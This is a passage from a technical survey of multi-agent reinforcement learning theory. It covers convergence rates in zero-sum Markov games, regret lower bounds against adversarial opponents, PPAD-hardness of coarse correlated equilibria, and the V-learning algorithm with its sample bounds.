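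If the column player picks column 1 with probability $1/2 + \delta$, row 1's chance of losing differs between the two games by $4\delta\varepsilon$. Detecting this difference takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. If $\delta$ stayed at 1/2, $T$ rounds would be enough to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/2}$. But last-iterate convergence forces $\delta$ towards zero. If both players must stay within a gap $g$ of equilibrium, then $\delta$ is at most about $g$, and the row player has to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $g$. That takes about $1/g^4$ rounds, so the gap can't shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$.

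For average policies the gap can shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. For current policies the exponent is 1/4 for the root-mean-square gap and 1/3 for the expected gap. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds bring the average policies to within 0.01 of equilibrium but the current ones only to within 0.1 in root mean square. The slowdown disappears with joint-action learning, where the row player sees which column the other player chose and can estimate each entry of the table directly.

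### Regularised learning in zero-sum games

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) achieves the $t^{-1/4}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, in two-player zero-sum games with many states. The players learn from one continuous run of play and see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so no method can have a better exponent under the same conditions.

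The policies in each state learn to play a matrix game built from a value table $w$, as in the two-speed method. The main changes are in how the policies and $w$ are handled.

The log barrier adds a penalty $-\tau\sum_a \log \pi(a|s)$ to each policy update. The penalty grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, which pulls both players towards mixing. In matching pennies, this makes them spiral inward instead of circling endlessly. The log barrier also limits the effect of noise. A player sees a payoff only for the action it took, so it divides that payoff by the action's probability to get an unbiased estimate. If it takes an action 1% of the time, it multiplies that action's payoff by 100. The log barrier scales each action's update by the square of its probability, which more than cancels this factor, so a single sample can change a probability by only a small percentage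 of its current value. The penalty also shifts the equilibrium slightly, so its strength $\tau$ has to fall over time.

A 2023 method by Yang Cai and colleagues used a single value table both to average out sampling noise and to define the matrix games that the policies were learning. If the table changed slowly, its values were out of date, but if it changed quickly, the games changed too fast for the policies to keep up. Zhang averages out the noise with a separate running average, $z$, which changes faster than the policies and tracks the value of current play.

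The players keep $w$ fixed until play has visited every state. They then move $w$ towards $z$ by at most $\beta\tau$ in any state, where $\beta$ is a very small step size. This clipping prevents abrupt changes in the matrix games, however wrong $w$ is. The players also lower $\tau$ at this point, more slowly when $w$ is far from $z$.

The rate follows from these choices. The gap to equilibrium is proportional to $\tau$, and each pass through the states lowers $\tau$ by a fraction of order $\tau^4$, so reaching a given $\tau$ takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ passes. The gap after $t$ passes is therefore of order $t^{-1/4}$. With high probability, this bound holds at all steps of the run simultaneously.

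Cai and colleagues' method converged at a rate of about $t^{-1/9}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes a billion steps at that rate and ten thousand at the new one. Two other methods had reached $t^{-1/8}$, but only for the policies at the end of a batch.

The constants are large, however. The bound is proportional to

$$(A+B)\left(\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^9\,(t+1)}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions and $L$ measures how long play can take to reach a state. With two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 10$, the formula falls below 0.1 only after about $3 \times 10^{16}$ steps, even without the hidden factors. It is an upper limit on the gap, and real learners might do much better, but the ten thousand steps shouldn't be read as a forecast.

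Zhang's players are also less independent than those in the two-speed method. Both start from the same tables, know how many actions the other has, and know that the other's reward is the negative of their own, so they can compute identical copies of $w$ without communicating. In return, the method is both rational and convergent, whereas minimax-Q is only convergent.

### Which states the players can reach

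Zhang, like Cai and colleagues, assumes there is a finite $L$ such that play gets from any state to any other within $L$ steps on average, whatever stationary policies the players follow. This ensures that no state's values stay out of date for long, but it is a very demanding assumption because it must hold even for policies that nobody would want to play.

The matching game violates the assumption because play never leaves the state in which the game has ended. Starting a new episode after each ending doesn't help, because two players who both always show heads never reach an ending. Littman's soccer game also violates it, since two players who stand still forever never leave their current state. Random disturbances can make the assumption hold. If one step in a hundred moved the soccer players to a random one of the 760 states, $L$ would be at most 76,000. The number of steps in Zhang's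 bound grows in proportion to $L$, so it would be large but not prohibitive.

The other methods make different assumptions about which states play can reach:

| Assumption | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Any state can follow any other in one step, whatever the players do | Donmez and colleagues |
| Play reaches every state within $L$ steps on average, under all stationary policies | Zhang |
| Some joint action, repeated forever, keeps play moving through all the states | Maheshwari and colleagues |
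| Some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other | Ozdaglar and colleagues, Yongacoglu and colleagues |

The assumption in the last row is much easier to satisfy, and the soccer game does so. It is enough for those two methods because their players never stop exploring, so every state keeps coming up. (In the two-speed method, letting the temperature fall to zero removes the remaining error but requires a stronger assumption, close to Zhang's.)

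But an assumption that play can reach a state does not limit how long reaching it takes. Suppose two players are in a corridor of 20 rooms. In each room, both must pick the right one of two actions to move forward, and any mistake sends them back to the start. Some sequence of joint actions leads to the far end, so the assumption holds, but players who act at random get there only about once in $4^{20}$ (roughly a trillion) attempts.

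## Limits on learning against changing opponents

Two players can learn the corridor much faster than random play suggests. If they try the four joint actions one at a time in each room, they make at most 60 mistakes, because they can see whether each move took them forward. A changing opponent can hide that progress, and then even the best possible learner may need an extremely large number of episodes.

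### An opponent that scrambles the path

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give a simple reason to want more than equilibrium play. Suppose an opponent plays rock in the first half of a long series of rock-paper-scissors and paper in the second half. Equilibrium play breaks even on average, but always playing paper would have won half the rounds and tied the rest. So the natural benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, as in matrix games. For a stochastic game, regret after $K$ episodes is

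$$\text{Regret}(K) = \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V(\mu,\nu^k) - V(\mu^k,\nu^k)\right]$$

where $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the learner's and the opponent's policies in episode $k$, and $V$ is the learner's expected total reward in an episode. Researchers call regret sublinear if its average per episode vanishes.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that no learner can guarantee this in reasonable time if it can't see the opponent's actions. For every horizon $H \ge 2$ and every $K$, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which the learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

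$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}$$

The proof uses a combination lock. The learner starts in a single room and passes through $H$ further layers, each with two rooms labelled 0 and 1, one good and one bad. In a good room, one of the learner's two actions leads to the good room in the next layer and the other leads to the bad one. In a bad room, both actions lead to the bad room in the next layer. Only the good room in the last layer gives a reward.

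The correct $h$th action is the $h$th bit of a fixed, secret $H$-bit code $X$, flipped if the learner is in a room labelled 1. A second string $Y$, which the opponent redraws at random in every episode, determines which rooms are good.

In an episode with $H = 3$, $X = 101$ and $Y = 011$, the learner starts in a room labelled 0, so the right action is 1, which leads to a room labelled 0. There the right action is 0, which leads to a room labelled 1. The last bit of $X$ is 1, but the room's label flips it, so the right action is 0, and the learner gets the prize.

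If the learner gets the first action wrong and lands in room 1, it cannot tell whether room 1 is the good one, because $Y$ is random. The labels look like coin tosses whether the learner is still on the path or left it at the first step. The prize is the only useful evidence, and it shows only whether all $H$ actions were right. Each episode therefore tests one of $2^H$ possible codes, or one of 1,048,576 when $H = 20$.

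The square root in the bound comes from making the reward noisy, a standard step in such proofs. If each wrong code gives a reward with probability $1/2$ and the right code with probability $1/2 + \delta$, the learner needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tries of each code to find the right one. With $\delta$ around $\sqrt{2^H/K}$, $K$ episodes aren't enough, and the learner loses about $\delta$ per episode.

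With a horizon of $H = 20$, regret can't become sublinear until about a million episodes have passed. With $H = 30$, it takes about a billion. Bringing the average regret down to 0.1 takes at least 100 times as many episodes, ignoring constants. Neither extra computing power nor letting the learner remember the whole episode helps.

The rules of this game never change. The opponent has four actions, one for each way of assigning the learner's two actions to the next two rooms, and its policy for each episode encodes $X$ and $Y$. The scrambling is the same non-stationarity as before, because the opponent's policy gives the learner a new induced MDP in every episode.

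This opponent doesn't play to win, though. It loses whatever the learner gains, so its best strategy is to send the learner to the bad room every time. The minimax value of the lock is therefore zero, and a learner that never finds the code does no worse than equilibrium play. This suggests a weaker benchmark, the minimax value of the game. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark is of order $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many actions the opponent has. It is a form of V-learning, in which a player keeps one value per state and uses a bandit rule to choose actions there. The learner ends up hard to beat, but it may win much less than it could against a weak opponent.

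### What seeing the opponent changes

A learner that could see the opponent's actions would solve this particular lock quickly, because the opponent's action shows where both of the learner's actions would have led. The learner's two actions lead to different rooms from a good room and to the same room from a bad one, so the learner would notice each mistake at once and find the code one bit at a time.

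Liu and colleagues show that seeing the opponent's actions isn't enough for efficient learning in general. Suppose the opponent does nothing until the last step, then rewards the learner only if the learner's actions have matched a secret code. The opponent's policy is fixed but depends on the history, and its earlier actions reveal nothing about the code, so the learner again has to guess among $2^H$ codes. They prove that a game of constant size can force regret of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ against an opponent with a single history-dependent policy.

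Their proof is more general than my lock-keeper example, because such an opponent can imitate any problem with a hidden state. It keeps the hidden state in its memory, and its action at each turn is simply the learner's next observation. Markov opponents are no safer if there are several of them. An opponent that picks one of $H$ unknown Markov policies at random in each episode forces regret of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$, because the learner doesn't know which policy it is facing. (A single fixed Markov policy is harmless, since the learner then faces an ordinary MDP.)

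Learning becomes much easier if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, because the learner can then use its estimates of the game's fixed transitions to work out how each of its own policies would have done. Liu and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ against the best Markov policy, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 multiplies the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average regret by 16, but multiplies the number of codes in the lock by about a million.

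The exponential bound applies again if the benchmark includes policies that use the history, even when the opponent plays deterministic Markov policies and reveals them. The learner can avoid this bound only if the opponent draws on a small set of policies. The guarantee also covers only the number of episodes, not computing time. Liu and colleagues prove that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard even if the learner knows the game, is compared only with Markov policies, and faces an opponent who picks at random from a small, known set of Markov policies.

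### When everyone runs the same algorithm

Real opponents rarely behave like the lock. They are usually learning too, and in self-play the designer controls all of them. In a matrix game, if every player runs a no-regret rule, their record of play ends up close to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). But *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that, under standard computational assumptions, no efficient algorithm gives every player sublinear regret in a stochastic game, even when all the players use it.

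These assumptions concern PPAD, the class of search problems that reduce to this one: given one end of a line in a graph too large to write out, where each node has at most one edge in and one edge out, find another end. Another end must exist because the graph is finite, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in the class, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is one. Foster and colleagues have three results:

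| Players | Policies they may use | What is impossible | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | sublinear regret for everyone in polynomial time | PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| 3 | any | the same | nor a randomised one |
| $m$, in an unknown game | any | sublinear regret for everyone with fewer than $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries | none |

Here $\Omega(m)$ means at least a constant times $m$. A query returns the rewards and next-state probabilities for one joint action in one state. All three results measure regret against every policy, including those that use the history. They also hold for a central program that controls all the players, if it outputs a list of policies in which the players randomise independently.

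A record of play can be a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) when each episode is a single round but not when episodes are longer. Suppose two players of matching pennies have played each of the four pairs of sides equally often. As a record of single rounds, this is a CCE, because a player averages zero either by following it or by always playing one side. Now suppose each episode lasts 20 rounds, and the players keep the same pair of sides throughout an episode, cycling through the four pairs from one episode to the next. A Matcher who follows the record still averages zero, but a Matcher who watches the first round and then copies the opponent's side wins the other 19.

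In a one-shot game, a player must move before it can observe its opponent. In a long episode, it can identify which policy from the record the opponent is using and exploit it. If the record contains $T$ policies, about $\log T$ steps are enough to identify the one in use, so the opponent can avoid identification only if the record is exponentially long in the length of the episode.

The reduction starts from a two-player matrix game $G$ for which we want a Nash equilibrium. We build a stochastic game in which the players play $G$ many times per episode and the state records earlier joint actions. If a fast algorithm produces $T$ pairs of Markov policies with low regret for both players, the uniform mixture of those pairs is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the stochastic game.

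Suppose a player ignores its assigned strategy and tries to predict the opponent's actions instead. It keeps a weight on each strategy pair in the list and, after each action the opponent takes, multiplies the weight by the probability that pair gave to the action. Eventually its predictions are almost as good as if it knew the pair, so it can play a best response for the rest of the episode. If the strategies in use were usually far from a Nash equilibrium of $G$, one of the players would gain a lot this way. But nobody can gain much by deviating from an approximate CCE, so some pair in the list must play close to a Nash equilibrium of $G$ at some step, in some state. We can check every candidate in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for low regret would give a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria.

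The argument must change when the listed policies can depend on the history, because the opponent can then punish a player who deviates. Foster and colleagues add a third player, the kibitzer, who names a player and an action and collects from that player whatever the player would have gained by switching to that action. Punishing the kibitzer doesn't work, because it can always earn at least zero. Whether the hardness result also holds for two players with memory is open. The obvious extension of the proof fails because a polynomial-time algorithm is known for Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

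In matrix games, standard learning rules keep each player's regret at order $\sqrt{Tn}$ after $T$ rounds with $n$ actions each, whatever the number of players, even if players see only their own payoffs. In stochastic games, keeping regret low can be hard even with two players.

The theorem of Foster and colleagues applies only to players without shared random bits. Players who have them can spend the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes finding a CCE by V-learning, then use the shared bits to play it together, for regret of order $T^{2/3}$. V-learning doesn't contradict the theorem, because the equilibrium it finds may be a mixture of exponentially many independent policies.

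Measuring regret against a weaker benchmark may also help. Erez and colleagues report that their algorithm keeps each player's regret to order $T^{3/4}$ when the comparison is only with Markov policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues read this result more narrowly, as covering only players who affect each other's rewards but not the transitions, and list the general case as open.

### How far uncoupled learners can get

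Hardness results of this kind leave room for slow algorithms. In September 2026 Yorulmaz and colleagues gave one for players who share nothing during learning, neither policies nor random bits. It works in any general-sum game with horizon $H$, and after $T$ episodes the record of play is a CCE up to an error of order

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}$$

even against deviations that use the history. This is for full feedback, where each player learns after every episode the exact Q-value of each of its actions in every state.

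The main obstacle is again the unknown, drifting frequency with which a different policy would have reached each state. Their solution is to make it drift slowly. The chance of reaching a state at step $h$ depends on what the others do at earlier steps, so every player changes its early-step behaviour slowly and its late-step behaviour quickly. The step size at step $h$ is proportional to $T^{-\alpha_h}$, with

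$$\alpha_h = \frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}$$

For $H = 5$ and a million episodes, this factor is about 0.00001 at the first step and 0.42 at the last. Each player also uses the last episode's Q-values as a forecast for the next, so its error depends on how much those values change rather than how large they are.

The price is steep. Ignoring constants:

| Horizon | Error after $T$ episodes | Episodes for an error of 0.1 |
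|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-0.75}$ | 22 |
| 5 | $T^{-0.19}$ | $2 \times 10^5$ |
| 10 | $T^{-0.097}$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 20 | $T^{-0.049}$ | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |

The theorem's constants are large. For two players with two actions each and $H = 5$, its formula requires more than $10^{24}$ episodes, even with the best initial step size. This reflects a loose bound more than the algorithm's actual speed, since the distance from a CCE fell over 1,000 episodes in four small test games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game.

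Players who see only their own states, actions and rewards can use a similar method, holding their policies fixed for a block of episodes while they estimate Q-values. This adds a polynomial factor and requires the strong assumption that every state is visited with at least some fixed probability whenever all players explore a little.

In a game with discount factor $\gamma$, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so the players can cut the game off after $L$ steps and lose at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1/2$, an error of 0.1 needs $L = 6$ and about $2 \times 10^8$ episodes, again ignoring constants. An error of 0.01 needs $L = 9$ and about $3 \times 10^{21}$ episodes. For a fixed $\gamma$, the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. It is $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is more than any polynomial but less than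 an exponential.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that this is roughly the best possible. They assume the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", a stronger conjecture that the line-following problem takes exponential time. Under this hypothesis, finding even a rough Nash equilibrium of an $n \times n$ matrix game takes about $n^{\log n}$ time. They reuse the reduction from Foster and colleagues with episodes of only about $\log n$ steps, which is long enough for a watcher to identify the policy in use. Discounting over so few steps shrinks the payoffs only by a polynomial factor. Therefore, under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a short list of independent policies whose mixture is a CCE to within an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Closing the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is an open problem.

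### Equilibria that ignore the clock

The policies in these results can change from step to step. A stationary policy is easier to store and describe, and by Fink's theorem every discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium and so a stationary CCE. A CCE is easy to compute in matrix games, so we might expect a stationary CCE to be easy to compute in discounted games too.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing an approximate stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard, even for two players who take turns, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed accuracy.

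The construction lets only one player move in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) amounts to a Nash equilibrium. It then builds a circuit out of states. The probability that the mover picks action 1 in a state represents the value on a wire, and rewards and transitions force these values to obey logic gates.

A NOT gate, for example, could have player 1 move in state A and player 2 move in state B. In A, player 1 picks action 1 with probability $p$, and player 2 gets 1 if player 1 picks action 0 and nothing otherwise. In B, action 1 leads to A, and action 0 leads to a state where player 2 gets one half. Player 2 then picks action 1 if $p$ is below one half and action 0 if it is above, so B has the opposite value to A. The circuits may contain loops, and finding values that satisfy every gate at once is PPAD-hard.

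The same game would be easy with a finite horizon, because we could start at the last step and work backwards. We can't do this for a stationary policy, which has no last step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* accordingly lists Markov CCE that change with the step as learnable in polynomial time, alongside the hardness result for stationary ones.

The theorem requires the equilibrium conditions to hold from every state. If the conditions need to hold only from the starting state, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for an allowed error that shrinks as the number of states grows. Their hardness result for a fixed error depends on an unproven conjecture.

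Turn-taking games are a slightly unfair test of how hard it is to compute a CCE, since a CCE in them amounts to a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) removes this objection by studying games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions. Correlation can help in these games, but finding a stationary Markov CCE is still PPAD-hard, even with two actions per player.

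No-regret learning, however, is efficient in these games because one player alone determines how often play visits each state. The drifting frequencies that are a problem for Yorulmaz and colleagues therefore don't depend on anyone else's learning. The record of play gives a CCE in which a shared random seed picks a pair of stationary policies at the start, and the players follow them throughout. It is hard to replace that seed with a fresh signal in each state that follows the same rule every time.

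### Learning rules that run forever

These limits all concern time and data. Two theorems about matrix games, which are stochastic games with one state, rule out reaching Nash equilibria even with unlimited time and data.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic dynamics lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts its strategy using only its own payoffs and the players' current strategies. Such dynamics are called uncoupled because no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoffs.

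A game with three players and two actions each shows why. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three play each action with probability 1/2. Whenever player 2 does this, player 1 is indifferent between its actions. Player 1 must then keep its strategy unchanged, because it doesn't know the others' payoffs, and those payoffs may make the current strategies the equilibrium. The same holds for the other two players. So near the equilibrium, how player 1 changes its strategy depends only on player 2's strategy, how player 2 does depends only on player 3's, and how player 3 does depends only on player 1's.

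Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of those three responses. Small disturbances grow or shrink at rates given by the three cube roots of $abc$. If $abc$ is not zero, at least one root has a positive real part, because the roots lie 120 degrees apart in the complex plane. The corresponding disturbance then grows and moves the players away from the equilibrium, whatever their rules.

This doesn't contradict the convergence results for zero-sum games, since a rule that works only in zero-sum games doesn't have to allow for every payoff the opponent might have. Rules that use random moves can also avoid the limit. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell themselves found uncoupled rules of this kind that reach approximate equilibria.

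Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their dynamics can use everyone's payoffs, but must be deterministic, continuous and without memory. They give a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which, under any such dynamics, the places where play can settle or cycle are not exactly the Nash equilibria. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides, and the set of all strategy pairs is a solid four-dimensional region with no holes. If every starting point flowed continuously to the loop and the loop as a whole were an attractor, the region would have the same basic shape as a ring, which it doesn't. They prove a similar result for approximate equilibria, with errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

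The abstract makes the stronger claim that any dynamics must have starting points that don't end at a Nash equilibrium, but I don't think the theorem supports it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a rule that picks one Nash equilibrium and moves straight to it. This rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it moves away from all the other equilibria on the loop. The exact version of the theorem also requires a degenerate game, meaning one with a coincidence in its payoffs that a small change would destroy. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct dynamics that work, but finding them takes exponential time unless PPAD problems are easy. Both papers suggest that the real obstacle to learning Nash equilibria may be computational.

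### Games that avoid the worst case

Each of these bounds shows that there is some game or opponent for which every algorithm of a given type fails. The bounds do not measure how common such games are, and they do not apply to several familiar kinds of game.

The combination lock works only because the opponent controls where the learner goes. Tian and colleagues note that if opponents can change the rewards but not the transitions, there are algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against the best policy in hindsight. Games in which each player controls its own state are an example.

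The reduction from Nash equilibria doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming solves the underlying matrix game. The lock still applies, since it is itself a zero-sum game. However, it relies on an opponent that hides a code, which a player running one of the convergent methods for zero-sum games isn't trying to do.

The bound of $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries matters only for large groups. With two or three players in an unknown game, a learner can estimate every transition and reward and then compute a list of low-regret policies, although the other two theorems imply that this computation may be slow. Short episodes also help, since the lock with five steps has only 32 codes.

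## How many samples a group of learners needs

Estimating every transition and reward is practical with two or three agents, but each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state, so trying each one once takes ten billion visits to every state. This problem is separate from non-stationarity, since a central program that controlled all ten agents and estimated every joint action would need just as many samples. Researchers call it the curse of multiagents.

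### Trying every joint action

The most direct method is to estimate the game and then solve the estimate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it for a learner with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state, step and joint action. If an episode has $H$ steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples of each combination are enough to find an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$, meaning that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in total reward per episode by deviating. But there are $SH\prod_i A_i$ combinations, where $S$ is the number of states and $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$.

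Without a simulator, the players must also find their way to each state. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, do this by planning with the estimates so far, adding a bonus for joint actions that the players have rarely tried, and then playing the resulting policies for one episode to get more data. For any number of players, they find a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) within about

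$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, as all the bounds below do. Take ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, a horizon of 10, and $\varepsilon = 1$, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The formula gives $10^{18}$ episodes.

For two-player zero-sum games, the Nash-VI algorithm needs only $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' action counts. The lower bound for any algorithm is $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. Since this bound depends on $A+B$ rather than $AB$, the product might be a limitation of the algorithm rather than a requirement of the problem. To check whether deviating would increase its return, a player only has to compare its own actions, which takes one average per action.

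### V-learning

V-learning uses this idea. It first appeared in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), for two-player zero-sum games, and Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended it to any number of players. Each player stores three things for every state $s$ and step $h$:

- a value $V_h(s)$, which starts at $H+1-h$, the most that anyone could still earn;
- a count of its visits;
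- a policy $\pi_h(\cdot|s)$, which starts out uniform.

There are no entries for joint actions, or even Q-values for the player's own actions. When the player reaches $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$th time, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from $\pi_h(\cdot|s)$, receives $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. It moves a running value for $s$ towards $r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t$ with step size $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$, and uses that running value as $V_h(s)$, capped at $H+1-h$.
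3. It reports its action and a loss of $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to a bandit rule for that state and step, which returns a new policy.

All the players do this at once, and none of them needs to see what the others did.

The bonus $\beta_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3A_i/t}$. It keeps the estimated values of rarely visited states too high, which leads the players to return to them. In the example, the bonus is $100/\sqrt{t}$, so the cap applies for roughly the first hundred visits to a state.

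The step size gives recent visits far more weight than the usual $1/t$ does. After many visits, the oldest fraction $x$ of them has a total weight of about $x^{H+1}$. With $H = 10$, the newest tenth of the visits has 69% of the weight and the oldest half has 0.05%.

The choice of step size matters because the early targets contain values that are much too high, and errors pass backwards from step to step. Under V-learning's step sizes, the target from any one visit has a total weight of $1 + 1/H$ across all later values. An error passed back through the whole episode therefore grows by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72. With a step size of $1/t$, the total weight of an early visit keeps growing and reaches about 14 after a million visits, so the error bound could grow by a factor of 14 at each of the ten steps.

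### How the bandit rule copes with drift

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss of that action. In the adversarial version, the losses can change arbitrarily from round to round. No-regret rules for matrix games work well for this problem when adapted to the limited feedback.

Suppose a player is visiting state $s$ at step $h$ for the $j$th time. Let $\ell_j(a)$ be the loss it should expect from action $a$, given the policies that the others are using in that episode. This number changes from visit to visit because the others are learning, and because the player's own $V_{h+1}$ is changing. The bandit rule guarantees that, for every action $a$,

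$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\left[\ell_j(\pi^j) - \ell_j(a)\right] \le c\sqrt{\frac{HA_i}{t}}$$

where $\pi^j$ is the player's policy on the $j$th visit, $\ell_j(\pi^j)$ is that policy's average loss, $w_j$ is the weight of that visit under the step sizes above, and $c$ hides a logarithm. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. A Q-learning entry is accurate only if its target holds still, but nothing in this inequality requires that.

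The bandit rule guarantees only that a learner does about as well as the best fixed action, which is the kind of guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) needs. It doesn't guarantee that the learner keeps up with each change in the others' play, which independent Q-learners attempt by best-responding to the others' current policies.

### Playing the result

The players' policies in the last episode need not be an equilibrium, so the players build one from their training history. To play one episode, they do the following:

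1. They draw a training episode $k$ uniformly at random.
2. In the current state, they look up all the visits to that state and step before episode $k$, and draw one of them using the weights $w_j$.
3. They play the policies they had on that visit, and set $k$ to the episode in which it took place.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 in the next state with the new $k$.

For instance, they might draw episode 700, and in the first state draw the visit from episode 640. In the next state, they choose only among visits before episode 640, and might draw one from episode 615. Each draw must come from an earlier episode because the value update in episode 640 used the next state's value at that time.

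All the players must make the same draws, so they need a shared random seed, which takes one message before play begins. Suppose that in the traffic-light game, Driver 1 went and Driver 2 stopped in half of the training record, and the reverse happened in the other half. Without a shared seed, each driver picks a past episode separately, and both go a quarter of the time.

No player can gain much by ignoring the draws and playing its own policy. In each state, it faces the same weighted mixture of the others' past policies that its bandit rule has already faced, and no fixed action does much better against that mixture than the rule did. A player that could exploit an ordinary record of play by watching the others would gain little here, even if it learned after every step which training episode they had just replayed, because the group makes a fresh draw in the next state.

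### The bounds, in episodes

Let $A$ be the largest number of actions any player has. The last column is for the example above, with $\varepsilon = 1$.

| What the players find | Method | Episodes, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, correlated equilibrium or CCE | Estimating every joint action | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i$ | $10^{18}$ |
| CCE | V-learning | $H^5SA$ | $10^8$ |
| Nash, two-player zero-sum only | V-learning | $H^5SA$ | $10^8$ |
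| Correlated equilibrium | V-learning | $H^5SA^2$ | $10^9$ |
| Any of these | Lower bound | $H^3SA$ | $10^6$ |

V-learning's bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of players, because every player learns from the same episodes. The bound for a correlated equilibrium is $A$ times larger than the bound for a CCE, because the bandit rule must also ensure that a player can't gain by replacing one action with another every time it was played. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently found the same bound for a CCE, and a bound $H$ times larger than V-learning's for a correlated equilibrium.

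V-learning's sample complexity is still a factor of $H^2$ above the lower bound. Jin and colleagues trace one factor of $H$ to the step sizes and think a more careful analysis of the bandit rule could remove the other. For two players and small $\varepsilon$, Nash-VI needs fewer episodes than V-learning unless both players have more than about $H^2$ actions.

**Some papers count steps instead of episodes, which adds a factor of $H$ to every bound.** Both Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list V-learning at $H^6$. In steps the lower bound is $H^4SA$, and Nash-VI needs $H^4SAB$. A new algorithm that needs $H^4$ steps can therefore look worse than an old one that needs $H^3$ episodes when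 the two are equal. (Li and colleagues' review of earlier work also gives the V-learning bounds with a product of action counts, which is a slip.)

### The price

The equilibrium that V-learning finds is awkward to use. The policy depends on the history, because players have to carry the index $k$ from state to state. They must also store their old policies, which takes $HSA_iK$ numbers for player $i$ after $K$ episodes, according to Jin and colleagues. In the example, that is $10^{12}$ numbers per player, although each episode changes only the policies for the $H$ states visited.

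Two-player zero-sum games avoid most of these difficulties. The players can make their draws separately, because each player's own mixture limits its losses whatever the other does. Jin and colleagues also give a variant in which each estimate $V_h(s)$ can only decrease. This is safe because every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value and the estimates stay above it. At the end, the players exchange the times of their last updates, and each can then compute an ordinary Markov policy.

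The guarantee covers only the policy that the players assemble at the end. Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that regret during learning has no guarantee, and the hardness of no-regret play is an obstacle to a guarantee against every policy. This matters little if the hundred million episodes take place in a simulator, but firms that learn by bidding in real auctions would have no guarantee on how much they lose while learning.

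### Markov equilibria and large state spaces

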